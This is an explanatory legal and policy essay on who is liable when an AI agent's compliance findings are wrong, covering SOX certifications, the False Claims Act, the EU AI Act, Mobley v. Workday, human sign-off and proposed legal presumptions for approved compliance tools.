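Knowledge is hard to prove even without an AI agent involved. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

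Section 304 of the Act, by contrast, requires no guilty knowledge. If misconduct at the company leads it to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover any bonuses that the two officers received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. An officer who honestly relied on a defective agent would probably avoid prison, but could lose the bonus if an employee had tampered with the agent's data.

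These rules concern reports to investors, so they would rarely apply to a statement about database encryption. They matter when an agent does section 404 testing and the officers rely on its findings.

### Government contractors

If the database company sells to a federal agency, the False Claims Act applies, and it requires much less proof of guilty knowledge. Under the Act, anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment, or causes someone else to, is liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Negligence isn't enough, according to a 1999 appeals court ruling excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time, not on what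 a reasonable person might have thought. An engineer's message that "the agent passes everything" would therefore be damaging evidence.

Recent cybersecurity settlements show how this works for self-assessments. Defence contractors score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110. In October 2021, LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself 110. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* alleges that the company knowingly billed the Navy without the required controls, but notes that liability has not been determined.

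Another contractor, MORSECORP, settled for $4.6 million in March 2025. It had reported a score of 104, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. It didn't correct the score until June 2023, after the government sent a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or Morse* describes this as the first such settlement based on a failure to re-evaluate and promptly update a score. A company whose agent recalculates the score every night could receive the same warning hundreds of times in a year, which would make a year's delay much harder to excuse.

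Under the Act, a company may pay double damages instead of triple if it gives the government everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of first obtaining the information and then cooperates, provided no case has begun and it didn't know of an investigation. No court seems to have decided whether the 30 days begin when an AI agent sends an alert or when an employee reads it.

Most of these cases start with an insider. ILC, an aerospace company, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over alleged security failures between 2018 and 2024. It had allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards. The whistleblower, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026). Whistleblowers across all industries filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025 (Mayer Brown,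 *False Claims Act Enforcement*, 2026). Replacing much of a security team with an AI agent also removes people who might have reported a false statement.

The settlements are weak evidence of what a court would decide about an AI agent. ILC's parent company settled without admitting liability, and Hogan Lovells notes that the government rarely litigates these claims. The firm also reports the Justice Department's view that a contractor can be liable even if nobody steals any data. None of the settlements depended on a tool's error rate. Under the text of the Act, though, a contractor that submitted an agent's perfect score without testing the agent would have trouble denying recklessness.

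### Providers under the EU AI Act

When the certified system is itself an AI system, the EU AI Act requires the provider to sign. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants) outside regulated products assess themselves through "internal control". They verify that their quality management system meets the Act, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and check that the design process and later monitoring match that documentation. The Act doesn't require a person to do the examining, so a provider could give much of it to an agent. Some biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product.

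The provider must then draw up a declaration of conformity for each system under Article 47 and keep it for ten years. The declaration must be machine-readable, but it also needs a signature and the signer's name and function. The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. A provider that had an agent examine its hiring software is still bound by the declaration if the agent made a mistake.

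A provider that breaches its duties under the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The Act lists intention and negligence among the factors for setting a fine, but doesn't state whether a blameless provider can be fined. The EU's highest court read similar wording in data-protection law to require at least negligence, but not that managers knew of the breach. If it reads the AI Act the same way, a fine will depend on whether the provider should have noticed that its agent was unreliable.

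No company has to sign such a declaration yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The vendor and the outside assessor

A company that pays for its agent's mistake will want the money back from the vendor, but its contract with the vendor will usually limit how much it gets. Software vendors commonly sell their products "as is", exclude lost profits and cap damages at a year's fees. If the company pays $60,000 a year for the agent and a customer wins $3 million over a false statement, the vendor may owe only $60,000, or 2% of the loss.

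The customer never agreed to that cap, but it must first show that the vendor owed it a duty of care. Courts have worried for a century about holding certifiers liable to everyone who reads their reports. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their report. Many states now use a broader rule for negligent misrepresentation, under which a professional who carelessly supplies false information for business decisions is liable to a limited group of people who justifiably relied on it. That group includes only those the professional meant to inform or knew its client meant to inform.

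An outside auditor fits this rule well, since a SOC 2 report states who may use it. An auditor can't defend careless work by saying an agent did it. A vendor fits less well, because it supplies software to the company and the company makes the statement. A vendor that hosts a "verified" badge for the company's customers has a weaker defence, because it gives them information directly.

European courts have considered an outside assessor's liability in the case of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such assessors have no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product, but must act on evidence that something is wrong. National law decides whether patients can sue, and French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent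 in 2021. An assessor whose AI agent reads every purchase record will have far more evidence of any problems. If the agent flags an order for industrial silicone and nobody follows it up, the assessor will be in a weaker position in court than one that never saw the order.

*Mobley v. Workday* has given plaintiffs in US employment law another way to sue software vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024 because, as Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, the federal law against employment discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She reasoned that the software was allegedly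 "participating in the decisionmaking process", unlike a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40.

"Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, not an AI agent. Chang argues that an employer keeps the *right* to control Workday's software, even though it can't see how the software ranks people, because it can reconfigure the software, override a result or end the contract. Tools that only recommend are the hard cases. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never reject the tool's recommendations, even if they are formally free to. That test would matter for compliance too, because managers may approve nearly everything an AI agent concludes.

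Chang counts the agreement between Lin's order, the plaintiffs' later complaint and California's 2025 employment regulations as strong evidence for the theory. The complaint adds little, since the plaintiffs' lawyers had an incentive to copy reasoning that had already worked. The regulations are more important. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who exercises a function that employers traditionally exercise, even through an automated system. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let claims under California law proceed in June 2026 because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from that state.

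No trial has tested the theory yet. Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim in 2025, and more than 15,000 have. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse broader class claims that could cover millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions", because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that hadn't. If that comparison holds up, it's a serious problem for the plaintiffs, though applicants' own reports of rejection or silence are crude evidence. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

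Even a win for Mobley would help a customer of the database company only indirectly. His claim depends on a statute that makes an employer's agents liable, and no general statute makes a company's agents liable for false compliance statements. If the company had downloaded a freely available model and built the AI agent itself, there might be no vendor to sue. Chang thinks a model's publisher isn't the legal agent of a company that merely uses the model.

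### Four ways the July statement could be false

Suppose the July statement, "Both controls worked from January to June", is false, thieves exploited the failure in May, and a customer lost $3 million. If the company promised in its contract that the controls worked, it has broken that promise whatever the cause, because breach of contract doesn't normally require fault. Everyone else's liability depends on what went wrong.

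First, the company might have given the agent false data. If an administrator backdated 40 approvals so that the access check would pass, the administrator and the company could face a fraud claim and, on a federal contract, triple damages. The officer who signed is safe from a perjury charge if she believed the statement, but she could still be questioned about warnings she ignored. The vendor is probably not liable unless it promised that its agent would detect altered records. An outside auditor could be liable if ordinary care would have revealed the backdating. The law is less settled if the data were incomplete by accident, for example because nobody told the agent about the database copied in April. The omission is an innocent mistake if one engineer forgot to list the database, but it starts to look reckless if the company had no process for keeping the list complete.

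Second, the agent might have misread good data. It may have read an email saying "renewal in progress" as an approval and let a contractor keep access after March 1. No person lied or knew of the error, so criminal charges are very unlikely. A customer claiming negligent misrepresentation would argue, as in *Moffatt*, that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make the agent accurate. Courts have yet to decide what reasonable care requires here. They will probably judge the company's decisions rather than the agent's, asking whether the company tested the agent on its own access policy and checked a sample of the results. Even if it did, the company would bear the loss under the contract, though the customer may bear it under negligence law.

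Third, the vendor might have known about the error rate. Suppose its tests showed that the agent passes 10% of noncompliant databases, but the vendor advertised only that 99.5% of passes are correct. A true statement can still be fraudulent if hiding a fact makes it misleading. The company could sue for misrepresentation, and a cap on damages often doesn't protect a vendor that committed fraud. Regulators could also act, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing put it at 53%. If the vendor knew that its buyers passed the agent's findings to federal agencies, it may also have "caused" false claims.

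An agency theory like Mobley's could work against the company here. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the work. If the vendor is the company's agent, the company might count as knowing about the 10%, even though nobody told it. A court might not apply this rule if the vendor was deceiving the company for its own benefit. If the vendor disclosed the 10% in an appendix to the contract, the position is much simpler, because the company had fair warning when it relied on the AI agent.

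Fourth, the officer might have signed without reading. This could accompany any of the other faults, and it doesn't by itself make the statement false. But if the document includes the words "I have reviewed the evidence", she knew that part was untrue, as the robo-signers did. On a federal contract, signing unread is close to the textbook meaning of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. She would argue that she trusted an agent with a good record, which may work if the company had measured that record and she knew the result, but not if she had only seen the vendor's advertising.

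### The dispute over human sign-off

One response to these gaps is to require a named person to sign each of an agent's conclusions. Supporters argue that this keeps a person responsible, because the signer has a reason to ask questions before signing and can be questioned by customers afterwards. Without a signer, the company can blame the vendor and the vendor can blame the company's data, leaving the customer to work out what happened from logs it doesn't control.

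The best-known objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator protects the system by taking the blame, despite having little control over it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

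That driver could have seen the pedestrian by looking up. A manager who reads "both controls worked" has nothing comparable to look at, and may not spot an error even with the evidence in front of her. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. These were specialists looking at the actual image, so there is little reason to expect a manager to do better with an agent's summary of an access policy.

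In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and similarly argues that people mostly can't do the oversight assigned to them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Vendors also have a selfish reason to favour human sign-off. Workday argues in its defence that recruiters make the decisions. A compliance vendor whose terms require "human review of all outputs" could make the same argument, even if it advertises that one manager can handle 5,000 findings a day.

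The objection is a convincing argument against punishing the signer, but a less convincing one against signatures. A company can remain fully liable for its statement even if no one could have caught the error, because it chose the agent and profits from using it. The signer should answer only for what she had the time, access and skill to check. If signers were personally liable for everything, the job would mostly fall to people who don't understand the risk or are too junior to refuse it.

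### What a meaningful review would involve

Nobody can review everything. If the agent decided 20,000 access requests between January and June, rechecking each for ten minutes would take more than 3,300 hours. The officer, or someone working for her, could do the following in about a week and a half:

1. Compare the agent's list of databases with a list from another source, such as the cloud provider's bills. A charge for extra storage in April might reveal the second copy.
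2. Decide 300 randomly chosen requests before seeing the agent's answers, which takes about 50 hours, then investigate every disagreement.
3. Read the record of checks that failed to run and of changes to the model or its instructions.
4. Follow up each alarm that someone dismissed, and ask that person why.

The company can also test how well a reviewer catches mistakes when she can see the agent's answers. Suppose it slips 30 wrong approvals, with their supporting emails, into her normal work. If she catches 24, and real errors are about as easy to spot, her review would remove about 80% of the agent's errors. If she catches three, it would remove only about 10%, and the company shouldn't advertise human review as a safeguard. She may miss errors because she has too little time or because the agent's explanations are too persuasive, so the company should address those problems before blaming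 her.

She also needs the power to refuse. If a late statement loses the company a contract and she reports to the sales director, she could lose her job for refusing. She should be able to take a disagreement to the board, or at least to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the sale.

It would also help to divide the certification among several signers. Many public companies already ask managers below the chief executive to certify their own parts of the accounts. For the July statement, an engineer could certify that the list of databases is complete, and the manager who grants access could certify the approvals. The vendor could certify which version ran and its measured error rate. That would make it much harder for the vendor to deny that it meant customers to rely on the error rate. The officer would then certify what she reviewed and what she found. Vendors will resist signing anything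 that customers can sue over, so the company would have to insist on it when it buys the agent.

An officer who did this work and still signed a false statement would be hard to call reckless. But no court appears to have ruled on how much checking of an AI agent is enough. Until one does, a careful signer's best protection is a record of what she checked and how long it took.

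## Proposals to give approved compliance tools a legal presumption

A careful signer doesn't yet know how much checking of an AI agent a court will expect. Legislators could remove some of that uncertainty by having a regulator approve certain tools and rewarding the firms that use them properly. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest three possible rewards:

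- Regulators might inspect the firm less often or less invasively.
- In an enforcement action, the firm might get a rebuttable presumption that it complied with the rules while it was using the tool.
- A statute might treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

These proposals are options for legislators rather than a draft statute. A firm would lose its protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it into a false finding of compliance. Ideally, the tools should resist such manipulation. Regulators would need to be confident that the tools achieve the desired results in real use, and several vendors should compete to supply them.

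Taken literally, the condition about incomplete information applies even to honest omissions. If the database company's engineer forgot to tell an approved agent about the database copied in April, the company would lose its protection. That is harsh but sensible, since only the company can keep the list complete.

### The automatability trigger

The idea of rewarding firms grew out of O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal for an "automatability trigger". Legislators could pass an AI safety law now but have it take effect only when AI can do much of the compliance work cheaply.

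Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain dangerous AI models without authorisation. It covers a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train, if the model would raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost by 50%. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system exists that:

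- can determine whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly marks no more than 1% of other models as covered, and misses no more than 1% of covered ones;
- is available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily interpret.

The numbers are illustrations, but the 1% limit on missed models shows how hard such a finding could be to make. To be 95% confident that a system meets the limit, testers would have to try it on about 299 dangerous models and see it catch every one. There may not be 299 such models in the world, and building them for a test would be reckless. O'Keefe and Frazier point out another danger, that someone could use the evaluation system to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

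A shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), admits that nothing in the proposed text forces the Secretary to make the finding that triggers the law, so an administration that dislikes regulation could delay it for years. The article also argues that an AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, but it accepts that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools do, in which case the law would take effect too late.

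A tool that met this trigger still wouldn't justify a presumption of compliance, because it would show whether the law covers a model but not whether the company exported it.

### Cheaper compliance and licensed regulators

The law professor Paul Ohm is even more optimistic about costs. His *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Much compliance work consists of reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports, which language models already do well. Ohm's "burden" excludes the changes that a rule requires, so for the database company it would include documenting the encryption but not encrypting the data. Ohm also accepts that AI can't fully automate some duties, such as consulting the public or having a board scrutinise a decision. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining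 costs to be larger than Ohm does, and note that a forecast of cheap compliance doesn't help a firm that has to comply today.

Even if Ohm is right about costs, lower costs don't make an attestation more believable. A report that took an auditor three weeks is at least some evidence that someone examined the firm. If an agent can write one in a minute, a firm in breach can get a report as easily as a firm that complies. Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI is too error-prone for simple compliance work, the case for regulating AI is stronger. That may be true, but it doesn't justify presuming that a tool's findings are right. Ohm also warns that cheap compliance could tempt legislators to write laws too complex for people to understand. Nobody could then check a tool's findings against the law.

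*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensing the assessor rather than approving a tool. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each car company must buy the services of one regulator but can switch to another. The private regulator chooses its own methods, which may include AI. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that doesn't achieve the outcome.

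This gives the assessor something to lose, which an approved piece of software doesn't have. It also judges assessors by what happens after approval. But outcomes can be too rare to measure. Suppose ten private regulators share 1,000 companies, 2% of which are in breach. Each regulator then has about two clients in breach. If a regulator wrongly passes one of them, the government can't tell whether it was careless or unlucky. The plan should work better in banking because each bank provides thousands of transactions, and Hadfield and Clark suggest auditing random samples of them.

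### The EU's presumption about standards

European product law already uses a presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman traces the approach to 1985, when EU legislation began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. Article 40 of the AI Act, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, extends the approach to AI. A high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only to the extent that the standards cover them.

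According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission starts the process by asking the standards bodies for a standard. The finished standard includes an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

This presumption is much narrower than one about a tool's verdict. Suppose the Act requires a system to keep logs, and a standard specifies that it must keep them for six months. The presumption settles a question of interpretation, that keeping logs for six months satisfies the Act, but not whether a particular system does so. If the system deletes its logs after a week, the presumption doesn't protect the provider. But if an approved tool wrongly passed that system, a presumption based on the tool's verdict would protect the provider until someone proved that the logs were missing.

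People can also read a standard and criticise it before a dispute arises. Buying standards used to be expensive, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards. They report a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court that harmonised standards must be freely available. But even an AI tool's developer may be unable to read the tool's interpretation of a rule.

Another part of the Act offers a better model for AI tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, an assessment body that meets the relevant standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for such bodies. The presumption does not extend to the body's individual verdicts. A similar rule could presume that an approved AI tool was fit for the job but leave every finding open to challenge.

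But standards take a long time to write. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* reports that the European standards bodies were still drafting standards after legislators had adopted the Act. When the European Commission proposed the amendment that later postponed the Act's high-risk duties, it listed the lack of standards among the problems that could jeopardise those duties.

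### How often a pass would be wrong

Suppose 10,000 firms use an approved tool, and 200 of them are in breach. The tool wrongly passes 1% of firms in breach and wrongly flags 1% of compliant firms.

- It passes 9,702 compliant firms and 2 firms in breach, so only 2 of the 9,704 passes are wrong.
- It flags 198 firms in breach and 98 compliant firms, so about a third of the 296 flags are wrong.

Although both error rates are 1%, the tool's passes are far more reliable than its flags, mostly because few firms are in breach.

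If the tool's answers vary, a dishonest firm in breach could keep rewording its documents and rerunning the tool until it passes. With an independent 1% chance of a wrong pass each time, 69 attempts give the firm a 50% chance of getting at least one. Those attempts would cost $690,000 at $10,000 per evaluation but only $690 at $10, so recording every attempt becomes more important as the tool gets cheaper.

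The effect of this gaming depends on which firms the regulator examines. Regulators usually open enforcement cases because of a complaint, a leak or an accident, so firms in those cases are much more likely to be in breach than firms in general. The table uses a hypothetical set of 200 enforcement cases, with half of the firms in breach.

| Firms | Chance that a firm in breach passes | Wrong passes | Wrong flags |
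|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 2 of 9,704 (0.02%) | 98 of 296 (33%) |
| All 10,000 | 50% | 100 of 9,802 (1%) | 98 of 198 (49%) |
| 200 facing enforcement | 1% | 1 of 100 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| 200 facing enforcement | 50% | 50 of 149 (34%) | 1 of 51 (2%) |

In general, if *b* is the share of firms in breach, *m* is the chance that the tool passes one of them, and *f* is the chance that it flags a compliant firm, then:

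share of passes that are wrong = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Even with gaming, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of all passes are correct. But a third of the passes would be wrong in the enforcement cases, where parties would dispute the presumption.

### E-Verify, a presumption based on a computer's answer

The United States already has a presumption of this kind. Employers use E-Verify, a federal online system, to check whether new hires may legally work in the country. If E-Verify confirms a worker and the employer has followed the program's rules, the employer gets a rebuttable presumption that it didn't knowingly hire someone unauthorised.

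Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, estimated that the system wrongly cleared about 54% of unauthorised workers. The main reason was identity fraud, such as a worker presenting another person's details, according to FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010). But Dark Reading's *DHS E-Verify Program Flawed* notes that unauthorised workers accounted for only 6.2% of queries. Overall, 4.1% of the system's initial responses were wrong, according to the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify*. These figures imply that about 3.4% of confirmations were wrong. Much as in the gaming example, the system was accurate on average but missed about half of the people it was supposed to catch.

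The data come from 2007 and 2008, and today's error rate may be quite different. GAO, Congress's audit agency, later found that E-Verify was still vulnerable to identity theft and employer fraud. Jenks more recently testified to Congress that the system confirmed 97.8% of 21.3 million new hires almost instantly in the first half of fiscal 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many confirmations were correct.

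A presumption can tolerate such errors better if it concerns what the employer knew rather than the worker's status. The government can still act against a worker whom E-Verify wrongly confirmed, but an employer that honestly relied on the confirmation didn't knowingly break the law.

The protection may still be weaker than employers expect. In 2025, immigration officers arrested Jon Luke Evans, a Jamaican national working as a reserve police officer in Old Orchard Beach, Maine. A Department of Homeland Security official accused the police department of "reckless reliance" on E-Verify, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025), although she also called the system reliable and accurate. She added that using it "does not absolve employers" of their duty to verify that documents are authentic. *Employers have used E-Verify for years* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) cites experts who thought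 employers could do little more. An official's accusation isn't a court ruling, but firms should expect the government to blame them when an approved tool fails. A statute that creates a presumption should therefore state what else a firm has to check.

### Which rewards average accuracy can justify

Average accuracy is enough to justify fewer inspections. Suppose the regulator can inspect 500 of the 10,000 firms each year, and its inspectors always recognise a breach. Inspecting firms at random would find about 10 of the 200 breaches. Inspecting every flagged firm first, then using the remaining inspections on a random sample of passes, would find about 198 without gaming and 103 with it.

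A wrong pass also does little harm here. If firms game the tool, a wrongly passed firm's chance of inspection falls only from 5% to about 3%. The random inspections would also have about a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong pass, which would warn the regulator that firms might be gaming the tool. The regulator would lose that warning if it stopped inspecting passed firms.

A presumption in enforcement actions requires the tool to be accurate in contested cases. If firms in breach pass half the time, compliant firms are only about twice as likely to pass. A pass would then raise the probability of compliance from 50% to 66%, which is useful evidence but a poor basis for treating compliance as proved. A 1% error rate on ordinary firms doesn't help much, because the regulator would need to know how often the tool wrongly passes firms that later face an investigation. Few of the error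 rates that researchers have measured for AI assessors come close to showing this.

A rebuttable presumption might also change less than firms hope. The regulator usually has to prove a breach anyway, so a presumption that only requires the regulator to produce some evidence would rarely decide a case. It would matter much more if the statute required stronger proof than usual to rebut the presumption, or if the firm would otherwise have to prove its own compliance.

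Conclusive evidence of reasonable care is the hardest reward to justify. Using the tool would have to amount to reasonable care in every case the statute covers, though the tool wouldn't have to be right every time, since a careful firm can still break a rule. Suppose an engineer at the database company emails managers to warn them that the approved agent treats "renewal in progress" as an approval, and they do nothing. The company has given the agent complete information and hasn't manipulated the agent. If a court considers that proper use, a customer harmed by the mistake couldn't sue for negligence, however clear the warning was. A rebuttable presumption of care would let the customer use the engineer's email as evidence that the company was negligent.

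### Objections and replies

O'Keefe and Frazier would deter gaming mainly by denying protection to firms that manipulate the tool. That works only if someone discovers the manipulation, and the firm holds most of the evidence. A firm that wants the presumption should have to hand over the complete record of attempts and inputs, and should lose the presumption if it can't.

They treat dependence on a few vendors mainly as a problem of high prices, and suggest approving tools only if several vendors qualify. Hadfield and Clark would also consider limiting each private regulator's market share and making it easier for companies to switch. With more competition, however, a firm may choose the most lenient assessor. Hadfield and Clark reply that every regulator must meet the government's standard to keep its licence, and that competitors will have a reason to expose cheating. This reply is reasonable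 if competitors can see the evidence, for example after taking over a client, but much less convincing if the files stay secret.

Tools from different vendors can still make the same errors, since they may use the same underlying model. If they all apply a rule about "customer databases" as though it excluded backups, thousands of firms could leave their backups unencrypted and still be presumed to have complied. Lawyers make mistakes too, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one. A regulator should be able to withdraw the presumption for a single question without banning the tools.

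The regulator must also be able to judge the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier assume that it can, and hope that AI will help regulators with their work, though that AI could share the tools' errors. Hadfield and Clark are more worried about oversight. They cite the credit-rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. But they argue that a government could oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that the companies would pay part of the cost. They concede that the government would still need its own experts and robust funding, and that their plan can't create the political will to regulate.

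A regulator that lacks such experts could start with fewer inspections and keep deciding each case itself, as FedRAMP does when it receives automated evidence from cloud providers. After a few years of random inspections, it would know how often the tool had passed firms that were in breach. It could then decide whether a rebuttable presumption was justified, and for which requirements. Any presumption should expire when the vendor replaces the model.
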